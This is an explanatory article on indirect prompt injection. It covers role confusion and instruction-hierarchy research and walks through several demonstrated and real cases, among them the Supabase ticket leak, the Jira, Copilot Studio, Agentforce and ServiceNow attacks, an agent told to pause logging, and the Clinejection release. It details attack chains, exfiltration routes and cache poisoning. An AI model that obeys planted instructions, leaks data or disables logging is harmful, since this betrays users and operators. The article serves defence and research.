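# Real cases of indirect prompt injection: support bots, coding agents and hidden text in documents

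## What is indirect prompt injection, and what counts as a real case?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An attacker plants instructions in material that the software passes to the model, such as a web page, an email, a support ticket, a code repository or a PDF, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. The user did not write the instructions and often cannot see them. The damage depends on what the software can do. A summariser may produce a slanted summary, while an *agent*, a model connected to tools that let it act, may run a command or send private files to the attacker.

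*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) traces the weakness to developers of these applications combining their own instructions and other people's text in a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two separate.

### From a planted sentence to a changed answer

An LLM works on a single body of text, its *context*, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer of an assistant writes the start of the context, explaining what the assistant is for, how it should behave and which tools it has. The user's request comes next. If the request concerns a web page or document, the software fetches it and adds its contents. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted with some surprise that developers were building products on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, simply by joining strings of text.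 Today's systems put more structure around the pieces, but the model still receives one sequence.

In an invented example, the webmaster of a small museum adds a line at the foot of the visitor page asking any AI assistant to recommend the café's lemon cake. A visitor asks her assistant when the museum opens on Sunday. The software retrieves the page, strips out the layout and places the remaining text in the model's context, alongside the visitor's question and the developer's instruction to answer briefly. The model now has three requests: be brief, give the Sunday hours and recommend the cake. The right answer is "from ten until four". If the injection works, the visitor reads "from ten until four, and do try the lemon cake", and she has no way of telling that the recommendation came from the webmaster.

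The webmaster only edited his own page. He didn't break into any system, had no account with the assistant's maker and never met the visitor. The model could also have left the line out, or mentioned that the page contains a note addressed to AI assistants. Neither would count as a successful injection, because the model would have handled the line as part of the page's content without acting on it.

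### Why the model cannot simply tell who is speaking

A human assistant would know not to take instructions from a museum's footer. To give models some of this knowledge, developers divide the context into *roles* with special markers and train the model to rank them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and last the output of tools, which includes web pages and files. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an earlier proposal for such a ranking, compared a model without one to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

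But the model learns the ranking from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini extra training on conflicts between instructions, its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The company also reports better resistance to instructions planted in tool output. Despite these gains, the model still fails in some cases, and attackers can look for them.

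Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels fail. They trained small classifiers to read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. To control for writing style, they trained the classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different role markers. They found that the model does take in the markers, but that style can outweigh them. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and marker disagreed, text that sounded like a user registered as user text even inside a marker for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

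Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the user's text separately from the command so that the database can never execute it. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post judging it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison has become dangerous because it suggests that a fix exists. He writes that an LLM, unlike a database, has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will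 ever fully mitigate the attack.

Even a perfect label for the source of each word would probably not show whether an instruction is an attack, since users often want a model to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to install a project is asking it to follow the instructions in the project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software and usually explains how to install it. Willison (2025) makes the general point in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that LLMs are useful because they follow instructions in content. Whether an instruction is an attack then depends on what the user meant to delegate, and the model's context may not contain that information.

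### Direct injection, jailbreaks and ordinary malware

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president.

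Those people were attacking the bot by typing to it themselves, which makes the attack *direct*. The target of a direct attack is whatever the developer told the model to do. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (February 2023) considered attacks by someone other than the user. They named these indirect prompt injection and described what they could be used for, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that copy themselves from one email assistant to the next. They also found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, would end the session when a user typed text meant to defeat its restrictions, but followed such text when it arrived on a web page.

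Jailbreaking overlaps with direct injection, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Willison reserves "jailbreaking" for tricking a model into saying something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. He objects to treating the two as the same because a developer who thinks prompt injection means a chatbot saying something embarrassing will conclude that it is the model maker's problem. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, or at least a bystander.

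A single product can face both direct and indirect prompt injection. A customer who persuades a company's chatbot to give them a discount is attacking directly. If the same customer puts instructions for the model in a support ticket, and an employee later asks an assistant to summarise the day's tickets, the attack is indirect, because the employee is now the user and the instructions reach the model through the ticket.

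Malware also needs to be distinguished from injection, especially in cases involving coding agents. A *package* is reusable software that a developer installs from a public store, and installing a malicious one can be enough to lose control of a machine, with or without AI. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in code comments to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They acknowledged that importing a package already lets its author run code, but argued that the comments made possible an attack that only a manual review of the code could detect. A workable test is whether the attack depends on a model reading words and acting on them. If an agent picks a malicious package by name, and the package's installer then steals passwords, that is ordinary malware, even though an agent installed it. If a sentence in a README leads the agent to that package,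 the sentence is an injection and the package is the malware it delivers. Many cases involving coding agents combine the two, and the evidence for the injection can differ in quality from the evidence for the malware.

### The lethal trifecta, and harm that needs less

In June 2025 Willison gave a simple rule for recognising an agent that an outsider can use to steal data. Such an agent has what he called the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out, which security people call exfiltration. An agent can send data out just by putting the stolen text in the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click.

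Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an imaginary email assistant to show how the conditions fit together. A spam message contains an instruction to collect the private contents of the inbox and mail them to the attacker. The spam is the untrusted content, the inbox is the private data and the send function is the way out. The theft fails if any one of these is removed, for instance by letting the assistant read mail only from known senders, running it in a test environment with no real mail, or requiring a person to approve each draft. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed their products by closing the way out, so that the collected data could not be sent to the attacker. He worries more about users who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, encourages people to combine tools from different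 sources, which can bring the three conditions together unintentionally.

Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that the rule covers only theft. An attacker can get an agent to delete the files on a laptop without seeing them or needing an outgoing channel. Meta's version therefore widens the last condition to any ability to change state or communicate externally, and advises that an agent should have at most two of the three properties unless a person supervises it. Willison liked this version but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted content and the ability to change state as safe. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the private-data condition also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that access could only change things that do not matter. Meta nonetheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply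 is consistent with Meta's definition, but it leaves developers with the hard part, which is working out which of their systems are sensitive.

An attacker needs even less to skew a model's verdict. David C gives the example of software that asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The attack doesn't require the model to have tools or access to secrets, only a recruiter who relies on its score. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from its rule, calling it a "lower consequence" outcome. That label fits a manipulated hiring decision less well than it fits the lemon cake.

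### Four grades of evidence

Accounts of prompt injection mix incidents, curiosities, staged attacks and laboratory results, so it helps to grade them.

In a *confirmed attack*, an outsider has used indirect prompt injection against real users or systems, and someone has documented an effect. One example involves the coding tool Cline. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) reports Adnan Khan's account of an attack chain that began in the title of an issue (a public report filed against a software project), and AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta* describes the chain as ending in a malicious package release. One such case is enough to show that these attacks can happen outside a laboratory. It doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts that failed unnoticed, and it may not be typical, since conspicuous attacks are easier to discover than careful ones.

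*Planted in the wild* means that someone has found the instruction in live content but no effect is known. For example, Google searched an archive of the public web and found mostly pranks and experiments. Such a find proves that somebody published the text, but not that any model read or obeyed it, and the writer's purpose is usually guessed from the wording.

A *demonstration* is a case in which researchers made the attack work on a real product without a known victim. Greshake and colleagues' tests on Bing Chat are an example. They put instructions in a part of a web page that browsers do not display, opened the page themselves and let the chatbot's sidebar read it. In one session, the researchers played a journalist, and the chatbot drew out the journalist's name over several turns and then offered a link with the name encoded in it. The planted text set the goal but did not specify how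 to persuade the user. The test proves that the attack worked on the product that day, but the researchers acted as both attacker and user, and a later patch may have blocked the attack. Such results can also be fragile. In their Copilot test, the planted comments became much less effective when they were placed inside a larger application.

*Controlled experiments* repeat the attack under set conditions to measure a *compliance rate*, the share of trials in which the model follows the planted instruction. Repetition matters because a model can respond differently each time, so a single success could be a fluke or the norm. Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications with prepared emails and web pages. Those tests were controlled, but they produced examples, not a compliance rate, so they show only that the mechanism works.

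An attack's success rate depends on the wording of the attack as much as on the model. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a secret file. The plain command worked in 0 to 2 percent of trials on every model but one, where it worked in 26 percent. A more elaborate attack worked in 56 to 70 percent of trials across the same models, so the low figures alone would make these agents look safer than they are. Experiments of this kind cannot show whether real attackers are attempting such attacks, or which wording they would use.

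## How can a customer's support ticket turn a company's assistant against it?

Anyone can write to a company's support desk, and whoever opens the message usually has more access to the company's systems than the sender. An instruction planted in a ticket exploits that difference. Since 2025, security researchers have used tickets, enquiry forms and customer emails to extract data from test systems built on products from Supabase, Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

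### A ticket, a developer and a private table

The security firm General Analysis published the best-known demonstration in mid-2025. It involves Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. A program called an MCP server passes the agent's queries to the database and returns the results.

Understanding the attack requires knowing how Supabase keeps customers from seeing one another's data. An app stores all its customers' data in the same tables. *Row-level security* is a set of database rules that determine who may read or change each row. A typical rule for a table of support messages lets a customer see only the rows with her account number. If she asks for every message, the database returns hers and silently leaves out the rest. Some programs, such as a nightly billing job, need every customer's rows. For these, Supabase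 provides the *service role*, an identity exempt from the rules. According to SailPoint's *Supabase Service Role JWT*, a token for this role gives full administrative access to a project, including every table.

General Analysis set up a mock support desk. According to Tansive, a company that later replayed the attack to test its own defence, the desk's database had one table for tickets, one for the messages in them, and a private one for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's account of what happened next.

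The attacker files a ticket containing instructions for the coding agent to read the table of keys and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The text is stored in the database and has no effect until a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor's model then writes a query, the MCP server runs it under the service role, and the rows enter the model's context, including the attacker's instructions. The model treats these as part of its task. It queries the table of keys, which the service role can read, and inserts the contents as a message in the attacker's ticket. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the keys. Row-level security doesn't stop him, because the message is in his own thread.

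No single component was clearly broken. The support form accepted a customer's text, as it should. The database applied its rules, which exempt the service role. The MCP server ran valid queries from an authorised client. The model failed to distinguish the customer's words from the developer's, but no current model makes that distinction reliably, and no other component checked for the error.

This explains why the two companies seem to contradict each other. General Analysis said that the service role bypasses all row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP does not bypass these protections and that they "remain fully enforced", but concedes that the server may run with higher privilege, "as was this case". Both descriptions are accurate, but General Analysis's is more useful to a developer whose keys have been leaked in a support ticket.

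General Analysis played both the attacker and the developer, on a database it had filled itself, so this is a demonstration with no success rate. The attack also needed an agent with write access. Willison noted, in fairness to Supabase, that its documentation already recommended read-only access. He was struck that one MCP server supplied the whole lethal trifecta, because most such attacks depend on a user combining several servers.

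### What Supabase's measures stop

Supabase published its reply on 16 September 2025. Its author admits his first reaction was to dispute the set-up because, he thought, no security team would approve an agent with this much access to a live database. He then accepted that many of Supabase's customers have no security team. These customers build alone, with AI writing much of the code, and work directly on the database that holds their own users' data.

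To make the model less likely to obey injected commands, Supabase wraps query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them. It tested the wrapper on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also experimented with classifiers, models that try to spot dangerous text. Supabase says these steps reduced the risk without eliminating it, but gives no figures. A partial reduction is about what one would expect, since the warning is only more text in the model's context.

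Read-only mode would have stopped the attack as General Analysis ran it, because the agent could not have written the keys into the ticket. But the agent would still have read the keys, and if it can also fetch web pages or send messages through another tool, it can leak them that way. Supabase says that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

Two other settings would have done little against this attack. Project scoping confines the agent to a single project, which protects a developer's other projects, but the mock company kept its tickets and keys in the same one. Feature groups let a developer switch off tools the agent doesn't need. A guide by mcp.directory sensibly suggests keeping only the database and documentation tools for ordinary coding work, but General Analysis's attack needed just the database.

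Most programs that use MCP, Cursor included, also ask the user to approve each tool call. A developer who asked for a list of tickets and then saw a query on the table of keys would have good reason to refuse. Supabase recommends leaving approval on, but warns that people tire of approving calls and that part of a request may be off the screen.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. If the database holds only invented customers and worthless keys, an attack could succeed and still steal nothing of value. Supabase also suggests using an anonymised copy of real data, but this protects less. Removing names from old tickets does not remove a planted instruction, so the agent may still obey it, though it has less to give away. A developer who wants to know what customers are complaining about today can't use invented data or an old copy, because they need to read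 today's tickets.

In September 2025, Supabase was still planning the most relevant change, an MCP server that would use a project's existing permissions and row-level security, along with access tokens limited to particular tools and data. An agent working under those rules would no longer read the database as an administrator. If the developer's rules denied it access to the keys, a ticket could not give it access, however it was worded.

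### Borrowing an employee's rights

Giving the agent only the rights of the employee who uses it is safer than giving it an administrator's, but attackers can still exploit it. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), working for the security firm Cato Networks, showed this in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. They used Atlassian's ticketing system, Jira Service Management, and the MCP server Atlassian had released the month before.

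An outsider submits a ticket containing planted instructions through the customer portal. A support engineer then uses an AI model, Claude Sonnet in the demonstration, to process the ticket through the MCP server. The instructions lead the model to collect internal data that only the engineer is allowed to see and write it into the ticket. The attacker never connects to the MCP server. Every request comes from the engineer's account and is within the engineer's permissions, so a permission check doesn't block it. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

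The attacker at least gets no more than that engineer could have looked up, a limit that Supabase's service role did not provide. How much this limit helps depends on how much access the company gives its support staff.

Waizel and colleagues also ran a web search that found many companies with public Atlassian portals, which they called potential targets. A company can have a portal without using an AI agent, so the search is weak evidence of how many were exposed. They also describe an attack they did not test. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request that makes the agent post a link to a fake internal page on every open issue. When an employee opens the page, it installs malware on their computer. They don't explain how, and that step is ordinary hacking with no model involved.

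Atlassian responded publicly with a note to customers that does not name Cato. The note describes connecting an MCP client as the customer's choice and recommends minimal access, human approval before any action that changes data, and logs of what the agent does. Willison, in his post on *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything, and doubted that it could, given what the server is for. He proposed requiring a person to confirm any reply that an outsider could see before the agent posts it. This is narrower than approving every change, and employees may be more likely to accept it because it interrupts them only when text is about to leave the company. Cato, which sells the product that enforces such rules, suggested a rule that blocks or flags all calls to create, add or edit. That would also have caught the theft, but blocking all those calls would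 disable much of what makes a ticket assistant useful.

According to Snyk Labs (2025), Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity published an attack on Cursor on 1 August 2025. It used Jira tickets containing planted instructions for the agent to gather credentials and send them out. SecurityWeek adds that Zenity found hundreds of company email systems that open Jira tickets automatically. At such a company, an outsider may not need a portal, because anyone who knows the right email address can put text in front of a developer's agent.

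### Agents that read the inbox on their own

In all of these cases the attacker has to wait for an employee to ask about the tickets, but some support agents start work as soon as a message arrives. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of one that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. The agent watched an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant.

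Zenity Labs built a simplified copy of the agent for *AgentFlayer*. The copy had a file that matched customers to representatives, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce and a tool for sending email, and anyone could write to its inbox. The researchers first emailed it instructions to reveal how it was set up. It replied with the name of its file and, after another email, a list of its tools, including one internal to Copilot Studio.

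Once the researchers knew the names, they could write more precise instructions. The agent emailed them the entire file, which had about ten rows in this small copy, and then dozens of full customer records from Salesforce. Zenity Labs stresses that no employee had to click on anything.

This is close to direct injection, because the attacker writes to the agent and receives its answer. It differs in that the agent's builders meant it to sort customers' emails and pass them on to colleagues, and the sender had no authority to give it instructions.

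Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, so the attack shows a weakness in Microsoft's platform but doesn't show that McKinsey's agent shared it. Zenity writes that McKinsey let any email trigger the agent, but it based its description on a promotional video, which could have left out checks in the working deployment. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, called Zenity's report sobering, even though its author is openly suspicious of security researchers' reports. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that outsiders could reach over the public internet, but nobody has said how many of them would have revealed anything.

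Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity Labs concluded from tests that it was mainly a filter that detects injection attempts. The original emails stopped working. Zenity argued that such a filter can't cover every wording, though it published no reworded email that got through. It also advised builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That works for an internal tool, but a customer service inbox has to accept email from unknown addresses.

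Another Copilot Studio flaw became public in January 2026, when MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) listed it in the official register of software flaws. The planted text came in through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the text could trigger the agent's connected actions and email customer data to the attacker. Microsoft patched this flaw too. The case supports Zenity's view that the platform was still open to injection, but it doesn't directly test the 2025 filter because the text entered by a different route.

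### One form, three ways out

Salesforce sells agents under the name Agentforce, and researchers have extracted data from them at least three times through the same public form, Web-to-Lead. Companies put this enquiry form on their websites, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into the company's customer records as a "lead", a possible customer for the sales staff to follow up.

Noma Security reported the earliest of the three, which it named ForcedLeak, in July 2025. According to its full report, which Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*, the fields for names and email addresses were too short to hold an attack, but the description field took 42,000 characters. The researchers entered a few harmless questions there, along with a request for the email addresses of other leads and a request to end the reply with an image. Then, acting as an employee, they asked Agentforce to check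 the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft a reply.

That wording helped them because it told the agent to act on whatever the lead had asked, and Noma itself calls it "optimized". An employee who asked for a one-line summary might have got a different result, but Noma reports no results for other wordings.

The image's web address contained the stolen email addresses, so the server receiving the request only had to record it. Salesforce guarded against this with a list of the sites from which its pages could load images, but one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

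According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun to enforce "Trusted URLs", a control that keeps agents from sending output to unapproved web addresses. This blocked the route for sending data out, but strangers could still put instructions into the form, and an agent could still follow them.

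Security Boulevard reported in April 2026 that researchers had again planted instructions in a public lead form and got an Agentforce agent to return lead data, this time by email. A list of approved web addresses doesn't stop an agent that can send mail from emailing data out. Salesforce patched that flaw too.

Zenity reported a later attack, SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June 2026 and published it on 24 September. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how the attack got around Trusted URLs by using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's name, and the lookup can reach a server belonging to the name's owner. If part of the name is stolen data, the owner receives that data even if the page never loads. Zenity took company names and deal sizes,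 and said it could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce finished its fix on 18 August.

Salesforce's record fits Willison's observation that vendors tend to block the routes attackers use to get data out. Blocking a route stops every attack that depends on it, however the attack is worded. But Salesforce has to find every route, because an attacker needs only one that is still open.

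Many large companies use ServiceNow's platform for support requests. By default, its Now Assist agents discover one another and ask each other for help. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni planted a line in a ticket asking any agent that read it to email him data from somebody else's ticket. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent that read the ticket called on others with the necessary access. Limiting the tools of the agent that reads tickets is therefore not enough if it can call on other agents that have the tools it lacks. AppOmni found that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on.

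ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left the feature on by default. Costello mostly accepted that description, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI". He wants the feature to be off by default, and AppOmni recommends supervising the agents and separating their duties. He concedes that human oversight would undercut the automation customers are paying for.

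### No confirmed victim

All of these cases are demonstrations, and there appears to be no public account of an outsider stealing data from a real company by planting instructions for its support agent in a ticket, form or email. Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's advisory on the SharePoint flaw, which lists it as "Not Exploited". A public catalogue of AI attacks classifies both the Atlassian case, in PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, and the case of Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent as exercises.

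This is only moderately reassuring, because a theft of this kind would be easy to miss. The agent reads the data through a legitimate account and may send it out in what looks like a normal reply. A company that did notice might keep quiet. On the other hand, stolen keys get used and stolen customer lists get sold, and researchers have been publishing working methods for more than a year. If such thefts were common, at least one would probably have surfaced by now. Some attackers do intend to steal data this way. Khodayari and colleagues found that the planted web instructions meant to extract data are aimed mainly at support agents.

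The closest thing to a real incident is a story that Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, told the French technology site Clubic. A company used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Every request to a website carries headers, which are short technical fields, and some of them accept free text. Attackers used those fields to tell an agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent complied, the attackers carried out their attack unrecorded, and a last hidden message told the agent to return to normal.

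This story is hearsay. Merveille did not name the company, and the published account gives no date, product or technical record to check. For the story to be true, the agent must also have been able to turn off logging, even though its job was to read the logs. A careless company could have given it that access. If so, the attackers only needed to visit the company's website, without an account or a support form.

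## How did an issue title lead to a malicious release of Cline?

On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized person published a new version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. Anyone who installed this version also got a second AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking for it. That person used a working access token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The token was probably stolen through an attack that began with the title of a GitHub issue, which anyone with an account can file. Unlike the support-desk demonstrations, this attack reached real users.

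### From a title to a command

Users report bugs in Cline by opening issues in its public GitHub repository. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers began using Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort these issues. They used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called *workflows*, on a temporary machine whenever a chosen event occurs. Each new issue started a workflow that put the issue's number, title and author into a prompt and asked Claude to respond. Claude could read and edit files, search the web and run shell commands on the temporary machine.

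Claude Code Action, the Anthropic software that Cline used to sort bug reports, normally runs only for people who have permission to change the project's code. Cline turned off that restriction so that the bot would run for anyone who filed a report. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this effectively gave every GitHub user shell access.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. His disclosure describes a title that read like an error message, followed by a routine-sounding request to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub lets people fetch a change made in a *fork*, somebody's personal copy of a project, through the original project's address. An attacker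 could therefore keep the package in a fork and still give it an official-looking address.

A package can include a script that npm runs automatically during installation. Claude only had to install the package for the attacker's code to run, and it had no chance to inspect that code first. Khan tested this on his own copy of Cline's repository and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

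### From the command to the publishing tokens

An attacker who got this far controlled a temporary machine. The workflow could read Cline's code, which is public, and edit issues. The only valuable secret was a key for Anthropic's paid service. Cline kept its publishing tokens in a different workflow, which built and released a test version of the software every night.

The two workflows shared a cache. Building a JavaScript program means downloading many packages written by other people, and GitHub Actions can save time by storing them for the next build. Cline's nightly workflow looked for its stored packages under a name calculated from the project's list of dependencies, so an attacker could work the name out. Any workflow running on a project's main branch can read from this cache and add to it. Willison, summarising the attack, wrote that both workflows stored packages under the same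 name, but according to Khan and Rizwan the bot's workflow didn't need to use caching.

An attacker still can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows beyond 10 GB. The attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries are deleted, then save altered packages under the same names. This is called *cache poisoning*. It became much easier after 20 November 2025, when GitHub began clearing out oversized caches immediately instead of once a day. Khan had also published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the process.

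At around 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow would fetch the altered packages and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension. These tokens were for nightly test versions, but they also worked for ordinary releases because the extension stores issue each token to a publisher rather than for a single product, and Cline released its test and ordinary versions as the same npm package.

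### Ignored reports and a surviving token

Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He emailed a developer on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and tried the security address again on 7 February. He received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

Cline then began replacing its tokens, and for npm it deleted the wrong one. Staff checked the deletion on a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working tokens for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. He passed the warning to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases. Rizwan's post-mortem explains the mistaken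 deletion but leaves out this warning. Cline admitted in a message to Khan that he had been right and that it should have looked more carefully.

Version 2.3.0 appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later, partly because a user account had published it, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the unauthorised one was the latest release for about eight hours.

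### What 4,000 downloads mean

The attacker changed one file in the package, raising the version number and adding a line that installed the latest version of OpenClaw. The program itself was identical to the previous release. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer.

Rizwan calls the payload benign and says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine because it has broad access and can keep running in the background. He also points to a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29, but it probably matters little here because the Cline release installed the newest version available in mid-February. An agent with access to a developer's files and passwords is still a risk if the developer doesn't know it is there, even if nobody ever sends it an instruction. No account of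 the incident reports that the attacker tried to control the installed copies.

Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, but fewer machines may have been compromised. Build servers download packages repeatedly, often onto machines that exist for a few minutes, and mirrors and security scanners download packages without installing them. Some users also block installation scripts. But the number could also be higher, because a company may download a package once and distribute it internally to many computers.

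The 4,000 downloads are about what the package would normally get in eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security company Socket as saying that Cline's package had around 90,000 downloads a week, which works out at about 4,300 in eight hours. Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 4,000 downloads installed OpenClaw on a person's computer.

### How the token was probably taken

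Cline confirms that the bot was open to prompt injection, that an exposed npm token still worked after the clean-up of 9 February, and that a third party used it on 17 February. Rizwan describes the path from issue title to token as one an attacker *could* take, but never says that the token was stolen this way. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this path.

The best evidence that someone tried this attack is an issue deleted from Cline's repository. Bargury (2026) recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and describes it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. An account called glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i" in "github-actions", opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The title used the same ruse as Khan's and led to a package in that account's fork of Cline. The package's installation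 script would download and run a second script. Five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed its title to "user error". The account opened and closed further test issues until 31 January.

Khan found signs of the next stage in Cline's nightly builds. Between 31 January and 3 February, they failed in an unusual way, which he recognised as the trace Cacheract leaves when it doesn't install properly. He thought the bot was the most obvious way in but said he couldn't be sure.

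The evidence fits together well. Someone planted the right kind of title, the cache showed signs of poisoning within days, an anonymous person then claimed to have the tokens, and the npm token turned out to work. Any other explanation has to treat much of this as coincidence. But no public log shows that Claude ran the command on Cline's own repository, and there is no record of the token leaving the nightly build. Bargury says in one place that he couldn't recover the second script, but a list at the end of his report marks a copy as recovered. No published evidence ties the account to the anonymous email or to the release.

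Bargury nevertheless attributes the whole attack to glthub-actions with "HIGH confidence", and puts the theft of the credentials at the minute the issue was opened. That time can't be right if the theft went through the cache, because the next nightly build was about 22 hours away. The release is a confirmed attack on real users. Prompt injection is by far the most likely way the attacker got the token, but that is an inference.

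Khan's disclosure didn't cause the token theft, but his testing may have helped the thief. Snyk's article opens by saying that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it. Cline had removed the bot by then, so the attacker must have been using a token taken earlier, as Snyk's own timeline implies. Khan's copy of Cline's repository was public, and his trial issues had been visible there since 2 January. Bargury thinks glthub-actions found the method by watching Khan's activity on GitHub, which would explain the similar wording.

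A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. That attack hid commands in the names of code branches and didn't involve AI. According to Bargury, New Relic had set up the repository for bug hunters, and he concludes that the attacker was one of them and meant the Cline release as a demonstration. The mild payload supports this, but companies don't normally pay bug hunters to install software on their customers' computers.

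### Which change would have stopped it?

A bot that sorts issues must read them somehow, so Snyk's advice never to insert a stranger's text directly into a prompt would not have been enough. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an attack on one of Anthropic's own workflows, where the prompt contained only the issue's number. Claude fetched the issue with a tool, found a description made to look like an error message, and followed the instructions in it.

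Leaving Anthropic's default restriction in place would have blocked glthub-actions, but also most of the people the bot was meant to help. Even the default had a flaw that let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic fixed this on 16 January, 12 days before the attempt on Cline.

Khan recommended taking away the bot's shell and its ability to write files. Sorting issues requires neither, and without a shell Claude could not have installed the package, so this attack would have failed before reaching the cache. But the restriction relies on Claude Code to enforce it, and RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past its permission system and run commands. Removing the shell also wouldn't necessarily have protected the Anthropic key. Microsoft (2026) showed that an attacker could obtain it through Claude Code's file-reading tool, because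 that tool ran outside the sandbox Anthropic had built around shell commands.

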